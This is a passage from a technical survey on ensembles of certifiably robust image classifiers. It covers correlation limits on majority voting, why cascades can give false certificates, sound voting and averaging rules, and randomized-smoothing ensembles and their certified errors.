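Getting an actual limit instead of an upper bound requires an assumption about how difficulty varies. A common choice is the one-factor model. Each input has an ease $U$ that affects all members equally, and each member has its own luck $\xi_j$ on that input. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Member $j$ gets a hidden score

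$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

and errs if the score is below a threshold. The number $\rho$ is the correlation between two members' hidden scores. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a threshold of $\Phi^{-1}(e)$ makes each member wrong on a share $e$ of inputs.

A member's own luck is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. So on an input of ease $U$, more than half of all possible members err exactly when $\sqrt{\rho}\,U$ is below the threshold. Since $U$ is normal, the share of such inputs is

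$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

and this is the error that a majority vote approaches as it grows.

| Hidden correlation $\rho$ | Limit when members err 10% of the time | Limit when members err 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 7.6% | 0.46% |

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that, for yes-or-no questions and equally accurate members, this limit applies even to the best possible way of combining the answers. They also fitted a version of the model with a separate correlation for each pair to language models, and found that the hidden correlations averaged 0.55 on medical questions and 0.90 on film reviews.

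The hidden correlation $\rho$ is larger than the error correlation $r$, and confusing the two gives the wrong limit. At 10% error, a $\rho$ of 0.5 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.25. At these values, Breiman's upper bound on the error is 14%, while the limit in this model is 3.5%.

The model gives every input a difficulty strictly between zero and one, so as the ensemble grows, unanimous errors eventually disappear, but so do unanimous correct answers. An ensemble that grew forever would end up abstaining on every input. Whether real classifiers behave this way depends on whether some images are so easy, or so misleading, that every network gives the same answer. The model assumes no such images exist.

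### Pairwise correlation does not settle the outcome

Both the effective number of votes and the one-factor model summarise dependence with a single number. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could capture it. Even with only three classifiers, knowing that each is wrong half the time and that no pair is correlated does not determine how often all three fail together.

In one arrangement, the number of wrong members is always even, either zero or two of the three, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. In the opposite arrangement, the number is always odd, either one or three. In both, any two members err independently of each other.

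| Number of wrong members | Majority wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always even | 3/4 | 0 |
| Fully independent | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Always odd | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The pattern of errors that is best for a majority vote is the worst for a unanimous one. A majority vote does best when each error is either made by one member alone, so the others outvote it, or shared by every member, so that as many wrong votes as possible fall on cases the majority would already get wrong. For a unanimous vote, only the errors shared by every member matter. Members chosen because they do well in a majority vote may therefore be the wrong ones for reducing certified errors.

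Kuncheva and colleagues found the same pattern with more ordinary classifiers. They listed every way in which three classifiers can each be right on six out of ten objects. Three of the 28 combinations have the same positive dependence between every pair of classifiers, but their majority votes are right on four, six and eight objects. All three classifiers fail together on zero, one and two objects respectively, so the combination with the best majority vote again has the most objects that every classifier gets wrong.

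Over all 28 combinations, majority accuracy ranges from 40% to 90%. A majority, right or wrong, needs at least two of the three votes on an object. The classifiers cast 18 right votes in total, so the majority can be right on at most nine objects, which gives the 90%. They cast 12 wrong votes, so it can be wrong on at most six, which gives the 40%. By the same reasoning, three classifiers that are each wrong 1% of the time can have a majority error anywhere from zero to 1.5%. For a very large ensemble, the upper limit approaches 2%, twice the error of a single member.

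Twelve of the combinations beat the 64.8% accuracy of three independent classifiers, and most of these have pairs with negative dependence, meaning one classifier tends to be right where the other is wrong. In the follow-up, *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) found that the improvement is greatest when all pairs have the same negative dependence.

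Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, describe negatively correlated classifiers as very unlikely in real problems. Members drawn at random from one training procedure also can't be negatively correlated on average, because the variance of difficulty is never negative. If $n$ members all have the same pairwise correlation, it can't be below $-1/(n-1)$, since otherwise the variance of their summed votes would be negative. For a hundred members, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.01.

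### The Fashion-MNIST errors that survived 1,000 networks

In the MASKS experiment on pictures of clothing, 17 wrong verified answers remained after 1,000 networks. In each case, every network had listed the same wrong label. The first network listed a single, wrong label for 89 of the 10,000 images and several labels for another 90, so it listed a wrong label for at most 179 images.

If the other networks were similar and erred independently, two of them would both list a wrong label on about 3 images (179²/10,000), and three on about 0.06. Differences between classes could raise these numbers. At the extreme, all 179 images would belong to one category with 1,000 test images, such as trousers. Two networks would then share about 32 failures and three about 6, but with five the expected number would be below one. Even with such differences between classes, independent errors would not leave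 17 shared failures after a thousand networks.

The images that survived must have been extremely hard, because an image has even a 5% chance of surviving 1,000 separately trained networks only if each network lists the same wrong label with a probability of at least 99.7%. About 0.17% of the test images therefore behave almost like inputs with a difficulty of one.

The ordinary majority vote was wrong on 64 images, so at least half of the networks must have been wrong on each of them. If the first network's 108 errors were typical, these moderately hard images account for between 30% and 60% of an average network's mistakes. Adding more networks of the same kind would correct very few of them.

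It is less clear why these images were so hard. Hoseinpour Dehkordi and colleagues list inaccurate networks, a poorly sized set of noisy copies, and too few networks as general causes of wrong verified answers. More networks might still remove some of the 17, but probably only if hundreds or thousands were added. More noisy copies could help or hurt, since they might add either the true label or the shared wrong one to a network's list.

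There are at least three other possible explanations. Some of the images might be ambiguous even to a person, some might be mislabeled in the dataset, and the networks might have learned the same mistake from shared training images. All three are conjectures, although the published software does train all the networks in a batch on one set of images. The study reports no inspection of the 17 images.

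Each explanation would call for a different response. If the labels are wrong, the networks may have been right, and the true number of errors is below 17. If the pictures are ambiguous, the system should abstain on them, and more networks or more training data probably won't settle the right label. If the training data caused the errors, networks trained on different pictures should start to disagree about these images. Having several people relabel the 17 pictures without seeing the original labels would take little effort and begin to distinguish these explanations.

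## Which ways of combining certified classifiers keep the guarantee valid?

An ensemble's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is valid. This happens in a cascade, which returns the answer of the first member that has a certificate. Voting keeps the guarantee valid if the winning class has enough certified votes to stay ahead even if every uncertified vote went against it. Averaging the members' scores also keeps the guarantee valid if the certifier analyses the average as a single classifier. When the members were trained alike, voting and averaging raised certified accuracy only a little or not at all, and none of the experiments below counted certified errors separately.

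### A cascade can certify two different labels

A cascade tries its classifiers in a fixed order, returns the label of the first one that can certify its own answer, and treats that label as certified. If none can, it returns the last classifier's label without a certificate. This design is appealing because each later classifier only has to handle the images that the earlier ones could not certify.

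Mangal and colleagues proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's guarantee can be invalid even when every member's certifier is sound. Their counterexample needs only two members and two versions of one image, such as a 7.

| | Member A | Member B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1, no certificate | 7, certified | 7, certified |
| Slightly changed image | 1, certified | 7, no certificate | 1, certified |

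Neither member changes its label, so neither certificate is false, but which member has a certificate does change. A certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same label, but not that they also get a certificate. The cascade uses certificates to choose which member's label to return, so its answer changes from 7 to 1. An attacker could use this to turn a correct certified answer into a certified error.

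Cascades are also a poor way to reduce certified errors when nobody tampers with the images. If the first member certifies a wrong label, the cascade returns that label without running the others. Members added at the end can turn abstentions into answers but can't remove certified errors.

Mangal and colleagues tested 15 cascades that Eric Wong and colleagues had built in 2018, each with two to seven networks. They searched for small changes to images that would flip a certified answer. The worst result was on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, where they found such a change for 88.87% of the images that the cascade had labelled correctly and certified. Its claimed certified accuracy was 65.41%, but it stayed correct under the search on only 7.67% of test images. On CIFAR-10, they found such changes for 2.7% to 17.7% of the correctly labelled and certified images.

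In seven of the eight MNIST cascades, accuracy under this search fell below the certified accuracy of the best single network, so adding networks made the system less robust. All seven CIFAR-10 cascades stayed above that level, but this doesn't make their certificates valid, and a more thorough search might have found more counterexamples.

By contrast, using several certifiers on one classifier keeps the guarantee valid. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) describes a method that computes several certified radii for the same model and keeps the largest. Each radius is valid for the same label, so the largest is too. Extra certifiers don't change the label, so they can't correct a mistake, and they may certify a wrong answer that previously had no certificate.

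### Counting uncertified votes against the winner

Mangal and colleagues also found a voting rule that is sound whenever its members are. Each member reports a label and whether it has a certificate. Let $C_j$ be the number of members that certify label $j$, and let $U$ be the number of members without a certificate, whichever label they chose. The ensemble returns the label $w$ with the most votes overall, and certifies it only if

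$$C_w > U + C_j \quad \text{for every other label } j.$$

An attacker can't change a certified vote, whether it is for the winner or a rival, because that member gives the same label to every image within the limit. In the worst case, every uncertified vote goes to the strongest rival. If the winner would still be ahead, no allowed change to the image can alter the result. The same proof works when members' votes have different weights.

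With three members, the rule requires two of them to certify the same label. With five, two can still be enough. If two members certify 7 and the other three certify 1, 4 and 9, the ensemble certifies 7, because its two votes exceed the number of abstentions (zero) plus the most votes for any other label (one). The certificate is valid even though three of the five members disagree with the answer. A unanimity rule would abstain here, so the voting rule, though sound, can produce certified errors that unanimity would avoid.

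The gain in certified accuracy from voting depends on which inputs the members succeed on. Suppose three members each give correct certified answers on 50 of 100 inputs. In an example from Mangal and colleagues, the first member succeeds on inputs 1 to 50, the second on 26 to 75, and the third on 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Each of the first 75 inputs then has two correct certified votes, so the ensemble's certified accuracy is 75%. If all three succeed on the same 50 inputs, it stays at 50%. If they share only 25 inputs and each of the other 75 has just one correct certified vote, it drops to 25%.

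The networks from Wong's cascades came close to the worst case. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, so the networks could certify almost none of the same images. In one MNIST ensemble of six, the best network had a certified accuracy of 95.54%, while an equal vote of all six had 0.01%. When Mangal and colleagues let an algorithm choose the weights, it usually gave more than 99% of the vote to a single network, and the ensemble then did exactly as well as that network.

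### Three networks trained from different seeds

Mangal and colleagues then trained new networks in the ordinary way, three for each test. All three had the same architecture and used the whole training set, so they differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. The table compares their certified accuracy under an equal vote with that of the best single network. The last column gives the accuracy expected from three independent networks, each as good as the best one, calculated with the binomial formula for a majority vote.

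| Test | Best network | Sound vote of three | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, changes up to 0.1 | 95.61% | 95.56% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | 21.04% | 20.44% | 11.4% |

The vote had a lower certified accuracy than the best network in these three tests and in the other five that Mangal and colleagues ran. If the MNIST networks had been independent, each would have failed on about 4% of images, and two would rarely have failed on the same one. The real networks mostly failed on the same images, so voting did not raise certified accuracy.

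Correlation helped in the hardest CIFAR-10 test, where the best network gave a correct certified answer on only about one image in five. Independent networks with that success rate would seldom have succeeded on the same image, and the vote would have lost almost half of their certified accuracy. The real networks tended to succeed on the same easy images, so the vote kept nearly all of that accuracy. Correlation brings the vote's accuracy closer to that of a single member, which helps when members succeed less than half the time and hurts when they succeed more often. Condorcet's jury theorem has the same threshold of one half.

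The middle row seems to break this pattern, because the vote did slightly worse than independent networks would have. This is probably because the three networks weren't equally good. In that test, the algorithm for choosing weights gave one network about 96% of the vote, so that network alone determined the result. The weighted vote's certified accuracy of 42.35% must be that network's own, which is four points below the best. If the third network was no better, three independent networks would have reached only about 40.6%, less than the real vote did.

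It is unknown whether voting reduced certified errors, because Mangal and colleagues reported only certified and ordinary accuracy. In the MNIST test, the vote mislabelled 0.84% of images, compared with 0.98% for the best network, so it made at most 84 certified errors. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, it mislabelled 71.68%, so it could have made anywhere from zero to 7,168 certified errors. Tallying the wrong labels that at least two networks certified would give the exact number without further training.

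### Averaging can certify what no member could

A vote's guarantee is based only on the members' labels and certificates, so it must hold even if an attacker changes every uncertified vote at once. A certifier that analyzes the networks themselves may be able to prove more. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) introduced such a method, RobBoost, which takes a weighted average of the members' scores.

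For each member $t$ and each rival class, an existing certifier supplies two things: a starting margin $c_t$ and a list $L_t$ of how strongly the margin may respond to each pixel. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the true class leads the rival by at least

$$c_t - \epsilon \lVert L_t \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert L_t \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sensitivities, ignoring their signs. A weighted average of valid bounds is also a valid bound, so an ensemble with weights $\alpha_t$ has a margin of at least

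$$\sum_t \alpha_t c_t - \epsilon \Big\lVert \sum_t \alpha_t L_t \Big\rVert_1.$$

The gain comes from adding the sensitivities before taking absolute values, so those with opposite signs cancel. Suppose an image has two pixels and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Two members both start with a margin of 0.25, and their sensitivities are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Alone, each has a guaranteed margin of 0.25 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.05, too low for a certificate. Their equal average has sensitivities of (1, 0) and a guaranteed margin of 0.25 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.15, so the ensemble gets a certificate that neither member gets alone. Under the sound voting rule, two uncertified members could not produce a certificate.

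RobBoost chooses the weights that give the largest guaranteed margins on the training images. To save time, Zhang and colleagues left out images on which every member's guaranteed margin was negative, reasoning that no ensemble could help there. The example above shows that an ensemble sometimes can, so their method may have missed some of the possible gain.

The measured gains were small. With twelve MNIST networks of different architectures and changes of up to 0.3, the share of test images without a correct certified answer was 38.60% for a plain average and 36.61% for RobBoost. With eleven CIFAR-10 networks, it fell from 51.68% to 49.51% at 2/255, but only from 74.50% to 74.27% at 8/255. (Zhang and colleagues call this share "verified error".)

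Choosing weights helped even less when the members were alike. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks with the same architecture, each on a random 80% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the plain average and RobBoost, which chooses the weights, both failed on 53.61% of images, about one point better than the best member. On MNIST, RobBoost failed on 42.84%, the best member on 42.98% and the plain average on 43.94%. In another experiment, they trained each new network to compensate for the earlier ones' weaknesses, and most of the improvement came from the first two or three networks.

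### A bound that improves with every member

Li, Xin and Zhang (2021), in *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model*, proved a bound on certified training error (the share of training images without a correct certified answer). The bound falls as the ensemble grows. Their networks are built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. An average of such networks has the same property, so for two classes the average margin is a certified radius.

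Suppose training image $i$ has an average margin of $\mu_i$ over all the networks that the training procedure might produce. An ensemble of $m$ networks will have a margin near $\mu_i$, with less random variation as $m$ grows. For $n$ training images and a radius $r$, Li and colleagues showed that with probability at least $1-t$, the certified training error is no more than the share of images for which

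$$r \ge \mu_i - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/t)}{2m}}.$$

The square-root term allows for bad luck in training and shrinks to zero as members are added, while the average margin $\mu_i$ stays the same. Adding members therefore makes the result more predictable, but it doesn't help with an image whose average margin is smaller than the radius.

The proof assumes that the networks are independent draws from the same training procedure, that their margins lie between 0 and 1, and that every network labels every training image correctly. Separate training runs can satisfy the first condition even when they share data. The last condition is much harder to meet, and it assumes away the central problem, because networks that label every training image correctly can't make certified errors on those images.

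The bound is also uninformative until the ensemble is fairly large. With 60,000 training images, as in MNIST, and 95% confidence, the allowance for ten networks is about 0.84. Margins can't exceed 1, so at a radius of 0.3 the bound on the error is 100%. It can first drop below 100% at 15 networks, but only if some images have average margins very close to 1.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, averaging helped small networks and slightly hurt large ones. Averaging ten small networks raised certified accuracy from 75.82% to 78.75% on MNIST and from 67.39% to 73.43% on Fashion-MNIST. Averaging five large networks lowered it from 93.14% to 92.77% on MNIST and from 79.01% to 78.47% on Fashion-MNIST. They also reported a rise from 29.54% to 33.42% for small networks on CIFAR-10, but the second figure is doubtful because the same ensemble classified only 31.38% of images correctly under an actual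 attack of the same size. Certified accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under attack if the certificates are sound and the test images are the same.

These results fit the more general theory in *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023), which derives conditions for an ensemble of robust classifiers to be more robust than any of its members. Averaging doesn't guarantee an improvement. Recent work has tried other ways of combining scores. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026), for example, weights each network by its certified accuracy and certifies the whole ensemble with randomised smoothing.

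### Proving that no single change fools everyone

An ensemble that answers only when its members are unanimous can offer a useful guarantee even if most members have no certificate. Suppose all members label an image 7 and one of them certifies that label. The certified member will still output 7 after any allowed change to the image, so the ensemble will either output 7 or abstain. However, one certificate is also enough to certify a mistake that all members share, so this rule can produce more certified errors than one that requires a certificate from every member.

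Jonas and Evans used this reasoning for their ensembles of specialised MNIST networks. It worked well for unanimous votes but failed almost completely for majority votes. With five networks, three needed certificates for the same image, which almost never happened because each network had been trained to resist changes to only two of the ten digits.

Checking members one at a time also misses cases in which every member can be fooled but no single change fools them all. Jonas and Evans recovered some of these cases by certifying the average of the members' scores. If the true class has a higher average score than a rival, at least one member must score it above that rival. That member won't predict the rival, so the vote for the rival can't be unanimous. A certificate for the average therefore also applies to the unanimous vote. With five networks, this method raised the share of test images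 with a guarantee from 84.1% to 85.3%. With ten, the share rose from 85.4% to 85.6%, so doubling the number of networks added only 0.3 points.

A more direct approach is to search for a single change that fools several members at once, as Amir and colleagues did with pairs of networks. Proving that no change fools both members of one pair protects a unanimous vote of any size that includes them, because a change that fooled every member would have to fool that pair. If this holds for every pair, no change can fool more than one member, so a majority vote of three or more members is safe too.

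Amir and colleagues used MNIST networks with only 30 neurons in the hidden layer, and checking two of them together typically took a few seconds. When they checked all five together, 35% of the runs were still unfinished after 24 hours. Ordinary attack methods are quicker but much less reliable. The verifier found a joint mistake in 49,978 of 108,000 checks on pairs, while the best of three attack methods found only 27,703.

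Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, considered an attacker who chooses at random among several changes. Suppose moving an input left fools one classifier, moving it right fools the other, and no single change fools both. An attacker who picks either move with equal probability will fool each classifier half the time. This matters if the system picks one member to answer and the attacker doesn't know which. Gross and colleagues call an ensemble robust if, whatever the attacker does, at least one member's average error over a set of images stays below a chosen threshold.

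They proved that checking this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Their program could handle two or three networks and two to four images, each shrunk to between 6 by 6 and 10 by 10 pixels, with a two-hour time limit. It proved several of these ensembles robust in two minutes or less.

Most of the successful proofs used a threshold of 100%, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. With four images, such a proof rules out only an attack that makes every network wrong on all four, so an attack could still fool every network on three of them. The proof also doesn't identify which network remains reliable, so a user can't use it to choose between conflicting answers.

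### Patches can only be in one place

Joint checking is easier when the attacker is limited to a small square patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, because a program can check every possible position. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023) used this in their MajorCert method, described in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*.

The ensemble has three members trained on the same images. One classifies narrow horizontal strips of an image, another classifies vertical strips, and the third classifies square blocks. Each member's vote is the most common label among the many pieces it classifies. A patch affects only the pieces it overlaps, so the program can work out which labels each member could output for a patch in a given place.

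MajorCert first checks whether at least two of the three members certify the same label on their own. If they don't, it lists every combination of votes a patch could cause at each position, and certifies the answer if the same label always wins. Suppose a patch in the top corner could change the first member's vote from 7 to 1, and a patch in the bottom corner could do the same to the second. Neither member can certify its label, so the sound voting rule would not give a certificate. But one patch can't be in both corners, and if no other position affects two members at once, 7 always keeps at least two votes and MajorCert can certify it.

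On CIFAR-10, MajorCert reached 71.1% certified accuracy against 2-by-2-pixel patches, compared with 69.7% for the best competing method that Zhou and colleagues ran. Against 5-by-5-pixel patches, it reached 57.8%, compared with 57.2%. Its ordinary accuracy was also higher, at 88.1%, so some of the gain may come from three members classifying images better than one, rather than from the more precise check.

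## Does averaging networks under random noise reduce certified errors?

Averaging several networks under random noise makes their combined answer more stable, whether that answer is right or wrong. It usually raises certified accuracy, but it can create certified errors on some images while removing them on others. The main experiments don't show which effect is larger, because their measures count only correct answers.

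Most of the certifiers described so far analyse a network's internal calculations, which becomes impractical for large networks. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size.

### From noisy copies to a certified radius

A smoothed classifier returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often to noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far such an answer is stable and gave a procedure for certifying it:

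1. Make 100 noisy copies by adding a separate random number to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Note the most frequent label.
2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the label's true share of all possible noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the label with a certified radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise abstain.

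Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies as 7. The lower bound is about 0.897, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.897)$ is about 1.265, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63. An attacker could change 100 pixels by 0.06 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smoothed answer would still be 7.

The proof considers the worst classifier that gives the label the same share $p$ of noisy copies. A change of length $d$ to the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. The label loses the most copies if the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the change, and the label's share then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$. The share stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

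The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

As with other certificates, the label can still be wrong, because the 99.9% confidence accounts for the randomness of the noise samples, not for mistakes by the network.

### How averaging steadies the scores

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) ran each noisy copy of the input through $k$ networks, averaged their scores for each class, and smoothed the ensemble as a single classifier. The guarantee remains valid because Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier.

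The analysis concerns the margin by which one class's average score leads another's. A network's margin varies for two reasons: chance events in its training and the noise on the particular copy. Averaging leaves the mean margin unchanged but multiplies each part of its variance by

$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

where $\zeta$ is the correlation between two networks for that part. The factor approaches $\zeta$ as $k$ grows. (It is one divided by the effective number of votes.)

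Horváth and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and estimated a correlation between networks of about zero for the training part and about 0.82 for the noise part. On a given image, chance events in training affected each network separately, but noise that lowered one network's margin usually lowered the others' too. With these correlations, averaging 50 networks removes 98% of the training variance but only 18% of the noise variance.

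Whatever the correlation between the networks, $k$ of them achieve $1-1/k$ of the reduction that an unlimited number would. Three networks therefore achieve 67% and five achieve 80%, which fits the measured results for the same kind of network. The average certified radius below counts an image's radius as zero if the answer is wrong or there is no answer.

| Networks | Average certified radius | Share of the gain from 50 networks |
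|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.434 | none |
| 3 | 0.486 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.500 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.510 | 92% |
| 50 | 0.517 | 100% |

Horváth and colleagues also modelled a single image with 1,000 noisy copies. Going from one network to 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while giving one network 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by only 28%. Adding copies makes the estimate of a label's share more precise but doesn't change the share itself.

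The 191% is probably too optimistic in practice, since the model pools the variance from training and from noise, as though a newly trained set of networks classified each noisy copy. In use, the networks stay the same, so randomness in training shifts the margin equally on every copy. If the networks' average margin on the image is $m$ and noise makes it vary with standard deviation $s$, then with two classes and normally distributed margins the radius is $\sigma m/s$. Reducing the noise variance by 18% raises the radius by about 10%. The measured gain from 50 networks, averaged over many images, was 19%.

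### Better training leaves less to gain

In the largest CIFAR-10 experiments, Horváth and colleagues compared three methods of training 110-layer networks, using noise with $\sigma$ = 0.5. The plain method trains on noisy images, consistency training also penalises a network for changing its answer between noisy copies, and adversarial training adds deliberately harmful changes to the images. The last three columns show certified accuracy at different radii.

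| Training | Networks | Average radius | At radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 10.8% |
| | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 22.4% |
| | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 28.0% |
| | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 30.4% |

The ensembles had the best published results as of 2022. However, averaging raised the average radius by 21% with plain training but only 3% with adversarial training, probably because the stronger training methods had already made each network steadier under noise. A single network with consistency training also had a larger average radius than an ensemble of ten with plain training.

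The adversarial rows show that certified accuracy can improve even when the number of mistakes doesn't fall. On the 500 test images, the ensemble gave one fewer correct certified answer at radius zero than the single network did. Its average radius still rose because it certified larger changes on images that it already labelled correctly.

Ten networks take ten times as much computing as one, so for a fair comparison the single network should get a million noisy copies instead of 100,000. With plain training, the extra copies raised its average radius only from 0.535 to 0.552, far below the ensemble's 0.648. With consistency training, they raised it to 0.752, almost the same as the ensemble's 0.756. But most of that increase came from raising the maximum radius that can be certified, and the ensemble still had higher certified accuracy at every radius that 100,000 copies can certify.

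A few of the networks are often enough. In a test with $\sigma$ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues stopped after five of ten networks whenever those five gave a noisy copy the same label. The average radius was 0.583, the same as with all ten. Stopping after two networks when they agreed kept 81% of the gain.

Adding another network can also reduce the average radius. Combining one adversarially trained network with one trained for consistency gave an average radius of 0.572, compared with 0.546 for the better of the two alone. Adding a third network, which was trained by another method and was weaker on its own, lowered the average radius to 0.567, although accuracy at radius zero rose from 75.6% to 78.4%.

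### Choosing weights and combining rules

An equal average lets weak networks count as much as strong ones. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) instead learned a weight for each network, a method called SWEEN. They trained eight 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. At $\sigma$ = 0.5, the best single network had an average certified radius of 0.581, and the weighted ensemble had 0.691. The gain again depended on how the networks were trained. For three smaller networks trained to maximise the certified radius directly, the ensemble raised the average radius only from 0.793 to 0.796 at $\sigma$ = 1.

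Liu and colleagues proved that with enough networks, the best weighted average comes close to the best mixture that the training procedure could produce. Under their bound, halving the gap can take 16 times as many networks. Even the best mixture may mislabel some images, so adding networks may not eliminate errors.

Liu and colleagues report certifying SWEEN with Cohen and colleagues' procedure at 99.9% confidence. That guarantee is valid if the procedure treats the fixed weighted average as a single classifier. Horváth and colleagues objected that SWEEN doesn't give strong certificates for individual images because it doesn't account for the combined uncertainty of several statistical estimates. This matters if a system certifies each network separately, since ten certificates with 99.9% confidence each guarantee only 99% confidence that all ten are valid.

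Later researchers have tried to make the members more varied. In CEAR, Sadig and colleagues trained five networks with different amounts of noise and combined their class probabilities either by weighting each network by its certified accuracy or by taking the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the members' probabilities, so one outlying member has little influence on it. They also tested both rules on networks trained with equal noise. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

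| Method | $\sigma$ = 0.25, radius 0 | $\sigma$ = 0.25, radius 0.75 | $\sigma$ = 1, radius 0 | $\sigma$ = 1, radius 1 | $\sigma$ = 1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76% | 22% | 42% | 11% | 1% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 30% | 43% | 16% | 4% |
| Equal noise, median | 79% | 31% | 47% | 16% | 5% |
| Equal noise, weighted | 79% | 31% | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| Varied noise, median | 72% | 33% | 46% | 18% | 8% |
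| Varied noise, weighted | 76% | 36% | 47% | 20% | 8% |

Varying the noise helped most at large radii, where the weighted average did best. At small radii, the median with equal noise was as good or better. On MNIST with $\sigma$ = 0.5, the weighted ensemble with varied noise raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 39% to 58%, but lowered it at radius zero from 96% to 94%, so more images had a wrong answer or none.

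*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) imitates an ensemble with one network by running it on many overlapping patches of an image and combining the scores. The published procedure adds separate noise to each patch, which can make the certificate false. In the extreme case, four patches each cover the whole image, and a linear classifier's boundary is 0.25 away from the image. Averaging four separate noise draws halves the effective noise, so the formula gives a radius of 0.5, yet a change of 0.3 can flip the answer. To keep the guarantee valid, the procedure must add noise to the image once, before taking the patches.

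### When the average is wrong

If the mean margin favours the wrong class, an averaged ensemble gives the wrong answer more consistently than a single network does, usually with a larger certified radius.

Suppose there are two classes, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the wrong class leads on one image by an average margin of 0.5 across the networks that training might produce. This margin varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 from randomness in training and 1 from noise. A single network then has an 84% chance of labeling the image wrongly, and a typical network's wrong answer has a radius of 0.25. With the correlations that Horváth and colleagues measured, averaging ten networks raises the chance of a wrong label to 99.9% and the typical radius to 0.27.

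A unanimous vote has the opposite effect. If each of the ten networks had to certify the same label separately, all ten would be wrong only about 18% of the time, and the system would nearly always abstain otherwise. But when the right class leads by 0.5 instead, the ten networks agree on the right answer only 18% of the time, while the average is right 99.9% of the time. Unanimity therefore suits a user who wants fewer certified errors and will accept fewer certified answers than averaging gives.

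With more than two classes, averaging can also turn an abstention into a certified error. A network might label 45% of the noisy copies of a 4 as 9, 35% as 4 and 20% as other digits. No label has a majority, so the smoothed classifier abstains. If averaging raises the share of 9s to 55%, the ensemble certifies the wrong label, 9, with a radius of about 0.06.

The published figures give only an upper limit on certified errors. In the experiments with plain noise training, the share of images without a correct certified answer at radius zero fell from 34.2% with one network to 31.0% with ten, but these shares include abstentions as well as certified errors. For example, if the single network abstained on 10% of all images and the ensemble on 4%, certified errors would have risen from 24.2% to 27.0%. Cohen and colleagues' procedure returns a label and a radius for each image, so researchers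 could count certified errors directly from its output.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the share of wrong answers, which also limits certified errors. With high probability, a smoothed majority vote's error rate on new images is no higher than its error rate on the training images under a stricter margin test, plus a penalty. This holds even when the new images are changed within their certified radii. The penalty shrinks with more training images and grows with how strongly the network's layers can amplify their inputs.

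However, the voters in this theory are randomly altered versions of one network, not separately trained networks, and the bound doesn't fall as more are added. Jin and colleagues used the bound to design a training penalty that limits amplification, which modestly increased certified radii on four image datasets.

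## What changes when classifiers share training data?

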